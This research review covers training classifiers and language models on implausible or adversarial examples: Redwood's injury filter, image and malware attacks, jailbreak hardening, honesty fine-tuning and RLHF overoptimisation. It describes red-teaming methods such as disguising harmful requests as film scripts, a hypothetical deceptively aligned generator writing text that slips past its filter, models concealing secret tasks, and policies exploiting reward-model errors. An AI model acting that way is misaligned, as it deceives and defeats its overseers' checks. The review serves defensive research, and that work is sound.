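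Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the prompts. Let a(x) be the share of completions of prompt x that the classifier accepts, which they estimated by drawing 100 completions. Each accepted test completion gets the weight w(x) = 1/a(x), and the estimated failure rate is

F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the accepted test completions y, and c(x, y) is 1 if the completion contains an injury and 0 otherwise. A prompt whose completions pass half the time has half a chance of remaining in the sum and counts double if it does, so on average every prompt counts once. In the invented example, an accepted fight completion gets a weight of about 13 and an accepted calm one about 1.4.

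Reweighting also saved money. Ziegler told Filan that the team had already labelled its snippets when it realised it was measuring the wrong thing. By reweighting, the team could use one set of unfiltered snippets for all four classifiers, with different weights for each, instead of labelling a new set of outputs from each filtered generator.

For the first classifier, the weighted estimate was 3.0 failures in 100,000, close to the 2.8 from the simple formula. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the estimate depends heavily on which failures the test happened to catch. The weights add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so the two missed injuries had a combined weight of about 3. Both must have come from prompts on which the classifier accepted around half of the completions or more. The test happened to catch no failures on the violent prompts, where the formula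 predicts the highest rate. A single missed injury on a prompt with the maximum weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 100 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues warn that they probably overlooked a few such cases and that their error bars are too narrow.

Shlegeris noticed in 2021 that a developer could use the same effect. If the classifier has rejected 99 completions of a prompt and accepts the hundredth, that acceptance deserves more suspicion than usual, so the program could become stricter after each rejection.

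### Searching for failures

At 3 failures in 100,000, a person would have to read about 33,000 ordinary outputs to find one. The team therefore paid people to look for failures directly and trained the classifier on what they found, in three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors hand-wrote stories that contained an injury but received a low score, which produced 1,492 training snippets. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded such stories and people checked the results, which added 12,514 snippets. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious snippets in an editor that suggested changes, which added 4,904.

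The team removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added, so each classifier trained on the same number of snippets, 166,210. By the last round, adversarial text made up 11% of the training set.

Failures became harder to find. With the editor, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find one in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval 31 to 67). The last classifier also caught most of the attacks contractors had devised against earlier versions. Attacks on the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in them.

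On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference:

| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 outputs, simple formula | Failures per 100,000 outputs, weighted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.2 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
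| With assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

Replacing a ninth of the expected cases with peculiar ones did no visible harm here, though it ought to do some if labels are scarce. But each classifier missed only two or three injuries, too few to reveal a modest harm or benefit. Looser thresholds give better evidence because all four classifiers miss more injuries, which makes them easier to compare. Even then, the classifiers with more adversarial training did not do noticeably worse. Training this filter on text from outside the expected range therefore probably did little harm.

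The few misses were also mild. The four classifiers together missed only four different snippets, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious, because it mentioned that a character had died. One of the two that the last classifier missed was a remark that someone had not looked well, possibly because he was drunk.

### The team's correction

The failures that people found by searching could be much worse. Ziegler and colleagues reported that one of their researchers got an unmistakable death past the classifier after about an hour with the editor. In September 2022 the team published a correction saying its first announcement had been too positive. By then it had found, in about 40 minutes, another blatant injury that scored 0.10% and so passed even the strict threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* shows several such failures,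 most in prose so strange that hardly any real story would contain it.

The team gave several explanations. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had been hurt the day before. The training data therefore included few disguised descriptions of blatant injuries. The team had also rarely retrained the classifier, which let contractors reuse tricks that worked.

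The doubled search times may have been misleading. The team came to suspect that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks and give it higher risk scores, without getting better at detecting injuries in general. In a follow-up check, the team replaced the strict threshold with an ordinary 50% cut-off. The classifier then labelled more than 99% of held-out assisted rewrites as harmless, although about two-thirds of them contained an injury. It had evidently not learned to identify these texts as injurious, even if training had pushed some scores above 0.2%.

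One risk of adding data from outside the expected range is that a model may learn to treat it separately from ordinary data. Mohri and colleagues' language models could tell shuffled web pages from ordinary ones, which limited the harm the shuffled pages did. Likewise, a filter that can tell attacks from ordinary stories may learn little from the attacks that applies to the stories. The team that trained the filter thought more frequent retraining might have helped, because contractors would then have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary text.

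Two features of the project limit the conclusions that its failure supports. The classifier was small, and the team expected a larger one to recognize many of the injuries it missed. The definition of injury was also so broad that the team spent much of its effort on ambiguous cases. Ziegler told Filan that he would rather have defined the catastrophe narrowly and trained the classifier to reject a wider range of text around it. Borderline cases would then have served as a safety margin, so a mistake on one would not have counted as a catastrophe.

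The paper by Ziegler and colleagues appeared in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had little influence on later filters. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss the project in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, where Shlegeris says it went "surprisingly badly". He attributes the overly positive first announcement to pressure to look strong while Redwood was competing with the AI company Anthropic for staff. When he asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether the paper had helped with the company's constitutional classifiers, which screen the use of its language models for harmful content, Perez said it had contributed little or nothing.

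### Failures that the generator did not understand

At the start of the project, the team did not count it as a failure if the classifier accepted an injurious completion, as long as the generator also showed no sign of understanding that someone had been hurt. *Redwood Research's current project* gives the example of a fight in which priests aim deadly spells at a character, and the completion says only that a few of them succeeded. To find out whether a model had understood, Shlegeris let it continue the story. GPT-Neo and a smaller version of GPT-3 carried on as if nothing bad had happened to the character, while the largest version of GPT-3 got it right.

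The injuries stood in for a catastrophe, and the team adopted the rule because it was mainly worried about future systems that do harm knowingly. A generator that does not realise it has described an injury is a poor model of such a system. The rule also kept the team from spending effort on obscure sentences that a better language model would understand anyway.

Shlegeris had doubts about the rule at the time. One might expect a cautious filter to reject whatever it cannot understand, and a developer who excuses those cases never finds out whether it does. The rule also needed a cut-off for how many of the generator's continuations had to mention the injury before the generator counted as having understood, and no value was obvious. The list of excused failures also depends on the generator. The same mistake by the classifier on the example with the priests would be excusable with GPT-Neo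 but a failure with the largest GPT-3.

In the published results, every accepted completion that the labelers had marked as injurious counted as a failure, whether or not any model understood it.

### Completions that the generator would not write

The people who searched for failures could write any completion, however unlikely GPT-Neo was to produce it. Ziegler told Filan that the team had considered training only on completions the generator would output, and that software could have screened out some text that was too odd to qualify. He thought that staying close to the generator's own text helped with reliability on ordinary stories.

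He gave two reasons for deciding against it. The practical one was that a further condition would have confused the contractors and slowed them down, when they already had to write something that was injurious, made sense and received a low score. The team preferred to have more examples, even if some were implausible. The delay is a serious concern when each example takes a quarter of an hour or more to find. It also reverses the labelling-budget argument, since restriction would have made every example more expensive.

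The other reason was that an advanced system's past outputs may not show what it "would produce" later. AI safety researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal, then behaves differently once it sees an opportunity. If such a model were the generator, it could start writing exactly the text that the filter wrongly accepts, and no sample collected beforehand would contain that text. Ziegler therefore wanted to know how hard it would be for someone in the generator's position to get an injury past the filter, and the contractors' search times were a measure of that.

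GPT-Neo had no such plans, so the second argument concerned a hypothetical successor to the generator Redwood used. But a generator's output can also change in more ordinary ways. The 2021 plan had a second stage, in which the team would train the generator with the classifier's score as its reward. This training favours any text the classifier scores as safe, including injuries it fails to recognise, so text that the original generator would never have written could become common. The team did not carry out this stage for the paper, but a developer planning something similar has good reason to train the filter on a wider range of completions first.

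If the generator will stay the same, there is a compromise between the two rules. The team could have let contractors write any prompt but kept only completions that GPT-Neo had a reasonable chance of producing from it. This would have matched Shlegeris's 2021 goal, which was about prompts. It would also have covered the danger in the accepted-output formula, since a prompt that makes nearly every completion violent can push the failure rate towards 10% even when each completion is of a familiar kind. The drawback is that the developer has to choose a probability threshold for "a reasonable chance".

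Prompts can also drift without an attack. Filan suggested letting the filtered generator write a whole story, with each accepted sentence becoming part of the next prompt. The prompts would then increasingly consist of text the filter had accepted rather than human writing, which puts this case somewhere between the ordinary test and an attack. Ziegler expected such stories to become calmer and probably boring, which would make failures rarer. The team had not tried it.

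The project also didn't train a classifier on plausible attacks alone. All three rounds allowed arbitrary completions, so the results can show that allowing them did no measurable harm on ordinary stories, but not whether training only on plausible attacks would have made the filter more reliable on those stories.

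## Training on examples the generator would not produce

Other researchers have compared plausible and implausible training examples directly, first on images and later on text, network traffic and malware. In most of their experiments, the two kinds fixed different failures.

### Failures on and off the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. Nearly every possible list looks like static. Images of letters take up a tiny part of the space of possible lists, and a few quantities, such as the letter, its font and its angle, determine where in that part an image lies. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and it corresponds to the support. Adding speckles to the background takes an image off the manifold. Rotating the letter keeps it on the manifold, even if the resulting image is very rare.

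Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Once the letter and font are chosen, six numbers determine the image.

They attacked classifiers of these letters in two ways. The standard attack changes the pixels directly, each by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible. This moved the images off the manifold at almost a right angle. When they searched for the undistorted letter closest to an attacked image, they nearly always found the original. They explain that a well-trained classifier has a low loss all along the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in directions that lead away from it.

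The other attack changes the six numbers and leaves the pixels to follow. In general form, an encoder turns an image into a short code z, and a decoder, dec, turns a code back into an image. The attack looks for the small change ζ to the code that gives

max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no component of ζ larger than η,

where f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Because the decoder only produces images on the manifold, every failure found this way is an image that the dataset could have contained.

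The manifold is unknown for real datasets, so Stutz and colleagues trained generative models to approximate it, one for each class. With a single model for all classes, the search could have turned a handwritten 5 into a genuine 6, and a classifier that answered "6" would have been right. On handwritten characters, the search made changes such as removing the tail of an 8.

Training on these on-manifold failures lowered the error rate on ordinary test images, most when training images were few. This fits the team's view that on-manifold failures are ordinary mistakes that a search finds sooner than random sampling. The gain was smaller on pictures of clothing, where the generative models matched the real images less closely. Training on pixel attacks made the task harder, because the classifier had to handle noise patterns as well as recognise letters. It needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as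 many training images to reach the same accuracy on ordinary images.

Better accuracy on ordinary images gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. The table shows the share of images classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as reported in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

| Attacks used in training | Ordinary images | Under pixel attack | Under on-manifold attack |
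|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.00% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On-manifold | 78.1% | 0.03% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose on-manifold training, and the resulting classifier would fail on almost every image under pixel attack. Training on both kinds of examples kept nearly all of the gain in ordinary accuracy and most of the protection against pixel attacks.

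On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, on-manifold training instead lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9%, slightly below the 80.7% after training on pixel attacks. The results on clothing suggest this may be because the generative model's images were not close enough to real photographs. A developer who wants only plausible examples needs some model of what is plausible, and errors in that model end up in the training data.

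### A detector trained on one generator

A detector of AI-made images does much the same job as Redwood's filter, and developers often train one using images from a single generator. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on real photographs and on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a text prompt.

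The team kept the prompt fixed and adjusted the starting noise until the detector labelled the picture as real. It collected 6,000 such pictures, six for each of 1,000 prompts. The detector had caught the pictures made from the unadjusted noise, so ordinary sampling would have revealed few of these failures. They were inside the generator's support, since it could produce them, but mostly outside its effective support.

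After further training on these pictures, the best detector averaged 94.6% accuracy across eight generators, seven of which had supplied no training images. The same training procedure with pixel attacks gave an average of at most 83.5%. The original detector had scored 79.2%, but its training had adjusted only the final layer. Retraining that layer alone on the new pictures gave 84.1%, so much of the improvement depended on training more of the network.

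These results are encouraging for a developer who has only one generator, since searching its unlikely outputs helped the detector with generators it had not been trained on. But some versions did worse on the expected generator. One built on a different network, ResNet50, fell from 99.3% to 84.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 while improving on most of the others. Even the best detector recognised only 34% of the AI-made pictures in Chameleon, a varied collection.

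### Cheap attacks as substitutes for realistic ones

An attacker can set each pixel of an image separately, but many other kinds of input have to obey rules. A program has to run, and a network connection that sends more packets also sends more bytes. Realistic attacks that follow such rules are slow to generate, so developers would like to train on attacks that ignore the rules and are quicker to generate.

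*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this substitution on three tasks. For text, the unrealistic attack changed single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A spelling checker would have caught 87% of the successful character attacks but only 7% of the synonym attacks. The second task was to recognise traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic attack changed the traffic statistics freely, and none of its examples met the constraints of real traffic.

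For malware, the realistic attack edited real Windows programs and ran them in an isolated environment to check that they still worked. Each example took about 45 seconds to make. The faster attack changed the numbers that the detector calculates from a program. This took 0.002 seconds, but a working program with those numbers might not exist.

The table shows how often each classifier was right under the realistic attack.

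| Task | No attacks in training | Cheap attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on the unrealistic attack also gave complete protection on two other botnet datasets, and it reduced ordinary performance less than training on the realistic attack did. On one dataset, the detector's ROC AUC (a measure of how well it ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, where 50 is chance) fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after training on the unrealistic attack and to 71.9 after training on the realistic one.

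Quadrupling the number of quickly generated examples left the malware detector's accuracy unchanged, and text classifiers trained on four times as many character attacks never caught up with those trained on synonyms. Following some of the rules did not help either. Another malware attack also changed only the numbers the detector takes as input, but it respected all the constraints the team had written down, such as consistent counts of imported functions. It took 36 seconds per example, almost as long as the realistic attack, yet training on it gave 75.8% accuracy, slightly below no hardening.

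Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the attacks change an input. They measured the direction of the changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measured size relative to the distance from the original input to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. In the botnet data, the unrealistic and realistic attacks had similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris data, both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic changes were about 2,000 times as large as the unrealistic ones.

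This explains why the malware result differed from the others, but not why botnets and text differed. The two text attacks were just as similar in direction, at 0.89 and 0.92, and closer in size than the attacks on the Neris data, where the realistic changes were four times as large as the unrealistic ones. Still, training on misspellings gave only partial protection. The team found that synonym attacks reached a wider range of inputs, with a spread 72% larger for positive film reviews, so misspellings may have missed many of the weak points. These measures suggest what a developer might check, but they are not a tested rule, because the study covered only three tasks and the team found the explanations after seeing the results.

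### Plausible prompts and altered embeddings

Developers have a similar choice when they train a language model to refuse harmful requests. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Searching for harmful changes to these numbers is much faster than searching for harmful wording, but the altered numbers may not match any text a person could type.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared training on altered embeddings with training on plausible prompts. They generated the prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it the start of a harmful answer and had it write requests that might have led to that answer. From 1,000 candidates per harmful behaviour, they kept the 16 that were best at getting a harmful answer from the model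 they wanted to protect.

For Llama 3 8B, the table shows the share of 100 harmful behaviours for which an attack succeeded. The last column counts a behaviour if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | Plausible prompts | Random alterations | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Altered embeddings | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Plausible prompts | 23% | 88% | 88% |
| Both | 32% | 0% | 36% |

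As on ImageNet, neither kind of training fixed the weakness that the other targeted. The same method produced the plausible prompts for both training and testing, so training on them probably looks more effective than it would against prompts written by people. The combined training also lowered the model's score for answering harmless requests from 66% to 46%, as did training on altered embeddings alone.

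Hu and colleagues also compared the 16 best prompts per behaviour with the 16 worst. Training on the best prompts made the model resist 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for the worst, when harmless requests were answered equally often. They conclude that training prompts must come from the plausible part of the distribution. But the ranking measured how well a prompt drew out a harmful answer, and all the candidates came from the same diffusion model. A natural request that the model already refuses would rank near the bottom. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on prompts that cause failures than for training on prompts that people would plausibly write.

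### Teaching honesty with foreign mistakes

In all these experiments, the unusual example was an input, and the model learned how to respond to it. A language model can also learn to write the example itself. Training on text from another source then makes it more likely to produce similar text, which may be unwanted even if the training achieves its main purpose.

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied this problem in self-report fine-tuning, a method for making models admit their errors. In each training conversation, the model first answers a factual question, wrongly in half the conversations. The user then asks whether it lied, and the model learns to confess if the answer was wrong and to stand by it if the answer was right. Earlier work had found that models trained this way also reveal hidden goals when questioned, although the training conversations contain only factual questions.

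The wrong answers normally come from outside the model. Chaurasia and colleagues suspected that training on them taught the model to make mistakes, so they tried using mistakes it already made. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each question from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They then made two versions of the training data with the same questions, format and number of examples. One used wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given, and the other used wrong options it never chose in ten attempts. They trained both multiple-choice and free-answer versions.

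To measure the side effect, they asked the free-answer models questions from another test, SimpleQA, that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained on foreign mistakes got 48% of them wrong. The model trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong, close to the original model's 9% on a repeat of the same questions. A model trained with the earlier recipe, which also used outside answers, got 43% wrong. Training on the model's own mistakes therefore avoided nearly all of the added errors.

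Training the model on its own mistakes, rather than on mistakes that were not its own, removed most of the benefit in one test. The researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was truthful. The score was the percentage of wrong answers the model confessed to, minus the percentage of right answers it falsely confessed to. The model trained on mistakes that were not its own scored 48, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, about the same as GPT-4.1 without the training. When the instruction was only to defend the answer, both trained models confessed reliably, but GPT-4.1 without the training did not.

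The gap was wider in a setting further from the training data, where the model acted as a tutor with a secret task, either to get the user to visit a link or to get their email address. The version trained on foreign mistakes almost always admitted the task when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably revealed it in response to open-ended questions.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that the model treats its own mistakes as true, so training on them teaches it to reject answers it treats as correct. They made two sets of the model's mistakes, matched for question difficulty. GPT-4.1 had given the wrong answer in an average of 13% of its attempts for one set and 65% for the other. If strong belief were the obstacle, training on the 13% set should have worked better. Both sets gave nearly the same result on the tutoring test, far below the result from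 foreign mistakes.

The other explanation was that the model had learned to disown only answers it would have given itself. If so, it should have failed to reject wrong answers it would not have given, but both trained models rejected 89% of these. The model trained on its own mistakes also rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model, but this greater readiness to admit factual errors did not carry over to admitting a secret task.

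The researchers now suspect that honesty transfers when the training reports agree with what the model's behaviour suggests it believes. They cannot check this hypothesis by examining GPT-4.1's internal workings. The experiment also cannot fully distinguish a foreign answer from one the model gives no credence to, because the researchers chose foreign answers that never appeared.

All the results come from one model and mostly from one random seed. The choice of 100 test questions can't explain the difference between 48 and 5, but another training run could give a different gap. If the result holds, the right choice of data depends on how the model will be used. An auditor could train a copy on foreign mistakes, question it about hidden goals and then discard it, but that copy would be unsuitable for deployment to answer factual questions.

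### Correcting a model on its own answers

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, that training on a model's own answers transfers better. Their method starts with two copies of one model, a student and a teacher that stays fixed. The student gets a prompt with an addition it should ignore, such as a user's claim that a wrong answer is correct. The teacher gets the same prompt without the addition.

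The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For each token, training reduces the difference

δ = log p_student(token | prompt with addition) − log p_teacher(token | clean prompt).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, δ is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. As the student changes, its new answers become the next training examples.

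In the comparison method, the teacher answers the clean prompts once, before training, and the student learns to reproduce those answers in response to the altered prompts. Across three models, the original versions chose the wrong answer the user suggested 15.4% of the time. Training lowered this to 11.2% with the fixed answers and 8.1% with the student's own answers.

Han and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as a film script. On a fixed set of new jailbreaks, models trained on fixed answers and models trained on their own answers did about equally well. The team then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. In the detailed results, the attackers succeeded on 12% and 4% of harmful requests against two models trained on fixed answers, and on 0% and 1% when those models were trained on their own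 answers. For the third model, the success rates were roughly equal. The paper's summary gives a larger average gap, with success rates of about 13% and 1%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Training on fixed answers also damaged other abilities more. The model gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three general tests after training on fixed answers to resist user pressure, compared with at most about 7 after training on its own answers. When it was trained on fixed answers to resist jailbreaks, its scores on all three tests fell to single digits.

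But the methods differed in their loss functions as well as in the source of the text. In the jailbreak experiments, the fixed-answer method also had a learning rate ten times as high (5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶) and one answer per prompt instead of three to eight. A high learning rate alone can damage a model's existing abilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) argues that the field's comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training usually change the objective and the supervision too.

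*CroCo* (2026), which studies how to improve models in several languages, gives a cleaner comparison. It trained EuroLLM-9B to prefer the better of two answers and changed only which model had written them. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when trained on another model's. The other model was smaller, so weaker answers may have contributed to the difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that on-policy methods preserve more of what a model can already do than fine-tuning on fixed examples.

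The apparent conflict over transfer comes partly from different uses of the term "on-policy". Chaurasia and colleagues apply it to mistakes they collected from GPT-4.1 before training began. Han and colleagues reserve it for answers that the student writes during training. They call their fixed-answer method off-policy, although it also uses text from the original model. That method, which did worse in the jailbreak experiments, is therefore the closest match to the honesty experiment's "own mistakes". Neither team compared text the model had not written with answers it wrote during training.

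The tasks also differ. Han and colleagues were extending a behaviour the model already showed on clean prompts, and they acknowledge that their method does not work well without a prompt that makes the teacher behave correctly. GPT-4.1 seldom confessed when told to conceal a mistake, so its own answers may have contained too few of the confessions the researchers wanted.

### When implausible examples are worth using

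Implausible examples helped most clearly when attackers could produce equally implausible inputs, such as altered pixels or scrambled prompts. When nobody can feed such inputs to the system, the examples' value depends on whether they expose the same weaknesses as realistic failures. The botnet examples did, the misspellings did in part, and the malware examples did not. A filter that will only see one generator's ordinary output won't receive implausible inputs either, and the best evidence there supports searching the generator's rarer outputs, as Zhou and colleagues did.

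The harm depends on what the model learns to do with the examples. If it only learns to classify or refuse them, it usually loses some ordinary accuracy or refuses more harmless requests, though Redwood's filter showed no measurable harm. Learning to write them can be much worse. Training on foreign mistakes led to a 48% error rate, although the same training also produced the honesty that transferred furthest.

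A small trial can save a developer from generating implausible examples in bulk. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a few such examples do not improve a model, more will not either. This held for the malware detector when the number of examples increased from 1,500 to 6,000. The trial still needs some realistic failures to test against, and a developer who has collected only expected cases may not have any.

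## When deployment moves outside the training data

Training data may match deployment when a developer chooses them but stop matching later. The developer's own training can cause this, as it might have at Redwood if the team had gone on to train its story generator against the filter. So can a product change, such as giving a chatbot tools and letting it carry out tasks on its own.

### How a policy drifts away from its reward model

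Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences, has this drift built in. It starts with a language model that has learned to imitate good answers, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

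1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

The reward model's training data were on-policy when the developer collected them, but every update to the policy makes them less so. After enough updates, the policy produces answers that are rare or missing in the reward model's data, and the scores become less accurate. This leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, in which the average score keeps rising while human ratings of the answers level off or fall.

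Developers limit the drift with a penalty on the distance between the current policy π and the original policy π¹. Training then maximises

average R − β × KL(π, π¹).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π¹) over the current policy's answers, so it measures how much more likely those answers have become. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

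When β is small, this factor can turn a slight scoring error into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the reward model scores all answers equally, except for one kind that it overrates by 0.5. It then predicts that people would choose such an answer over another 62% of the time, when they would be indifferent. The original policy writes this kind of answer once in 10,000 times. If β is 0.05, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and a fully optimised policy writes it about 69% of the time.

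Real training may stop before that point, but it moves in the same direction. This drift is worse than most other distribution shifts because the policy moves towards the answers that its reward model overrates. A hospital's mix of patients can also change, but not because its model misjudges them.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that more comparisons between the original policy's answers would not solve the problem if the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences exactly. Like the straight line fitted to a curve, such a model will only learn the best approximation for the original policy's answers, even with unlimited data, and this is usually not the best approximation for the current policy's answers. This argument might not apply to a more flexible reward model, but that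 model would still have few examples of answers that the original policy seldom wrote.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons and give them new weights. After the policy has trained for a while, they retrain the reward model and weight each comparison by

w = π(A) π(B) / (π¹(A) π¹(B)),

where π(A) is the probability that the current policy would write answer A to that prompt. People's preference between two given answers stays the same, so it cancels out. A hospital would have to estimate such a ratio, but language models calculate these probabilities exactly. The ratio requires overlap, as all importance weights do, and softmax formally guarantees it. The policy then trains against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the start of that round.

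They first tried this on a small problem in which the policy chose points in a square and the reward model had only four hidden units. The reward model ranked points well near the starting policy but badly further away. With standard training, the true reward improved at first and then got worse. When they reweighted the reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

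The main experiments trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, used in place of people, labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries and then measured how often each trained model's summary beat a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard RLHF | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
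| Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The figures for Pythia 1B are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs. On a set of short chatbot requests, the gains were only about 3 percentage points. The method needed no new labels and took 653 minutes instead of 549 for the smallest model. Further rounds helped that model a little, but the fifth added only half a point.

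The weights may have contributed little to these gains. If every token in two 50-token summaries has become twice as likely under the current policy, the weight for that comparison is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a few such comparisons would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore capped the ratio and raised it to the power 0.001. At these settings, no comparison's weight can be more than about 0.2% above normal, and a comparison with a ratio of 10⁻³⁰ still has 93% of the normal weight.

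Their own breakdown of the method also suggests that most of its gain does not come from the weights. In a single run with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without any correction to the reward model. The rest could come from the weights, from the different errors of a newly trained reward model, or from chance. A comparison with a reward model retrained without weights would help separate these explanations.

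Moving the reference point lets the policy go further from where it started. Since this helped, the old reward model must still have been useful on answers somewhat outside its training data, and the fixed penalty had been preventing improvements as well as errors. Loosening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

In the small problem with points in a square, the team used the weights at full strength. Reweighting is probably most useful in cases like that, where the old and new distributions overlap enough for the weights to stay moderate.

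### Collecting new comparisons in every round

Weights can emphasise only answers that the original policy generated. In iterated RLHF, a developer instead asks people to compare the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model on their choices and then continues training the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several versions of this method over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

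Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward model 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, again used in place of people, chose between two answers to each of 1,000 instructions per round. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the policy's true score (the one from the large reward model) collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Answers could be up to 256 tokens long. At that length, a divergence of 200 means that each token has become about 2.2 times as likely and the whole answer about 10⁸⁷ times as likely. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores at the same divergence.

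The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the small and large reward models, since averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the disagreement shrank at first, then grew again as the policy moved beyond the answers in the newest data.

Reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds performed best. Those trained only on the newest comparisons did worse, even though their data matched the latest policy most closely. Much of the difference probably came from the amount of data, since by the fourth round the pooled set had four times as many comparisons. When the team drew equally from all rounds but kept the total at 1,000 instructions, the reward models were only slightly better than those trained on the newest data alone. The older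 comparisons also stayed relevant because each policy in this test restarted from the original model and so produced similar answers again during training.

Restarting wastes the training from earlier rounds, so the team also tried continuing from the latest policy, which proved the least reliable choice. After the policy overoptimised again in the second round, its average score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model did not help, apparently because the long training had left the policy's answers with too little variety. Starting from a mixture of the earlier and later policies improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. A developer who notices overoptimisation late may therefore have to go back to an earlier model as well as collect new data.

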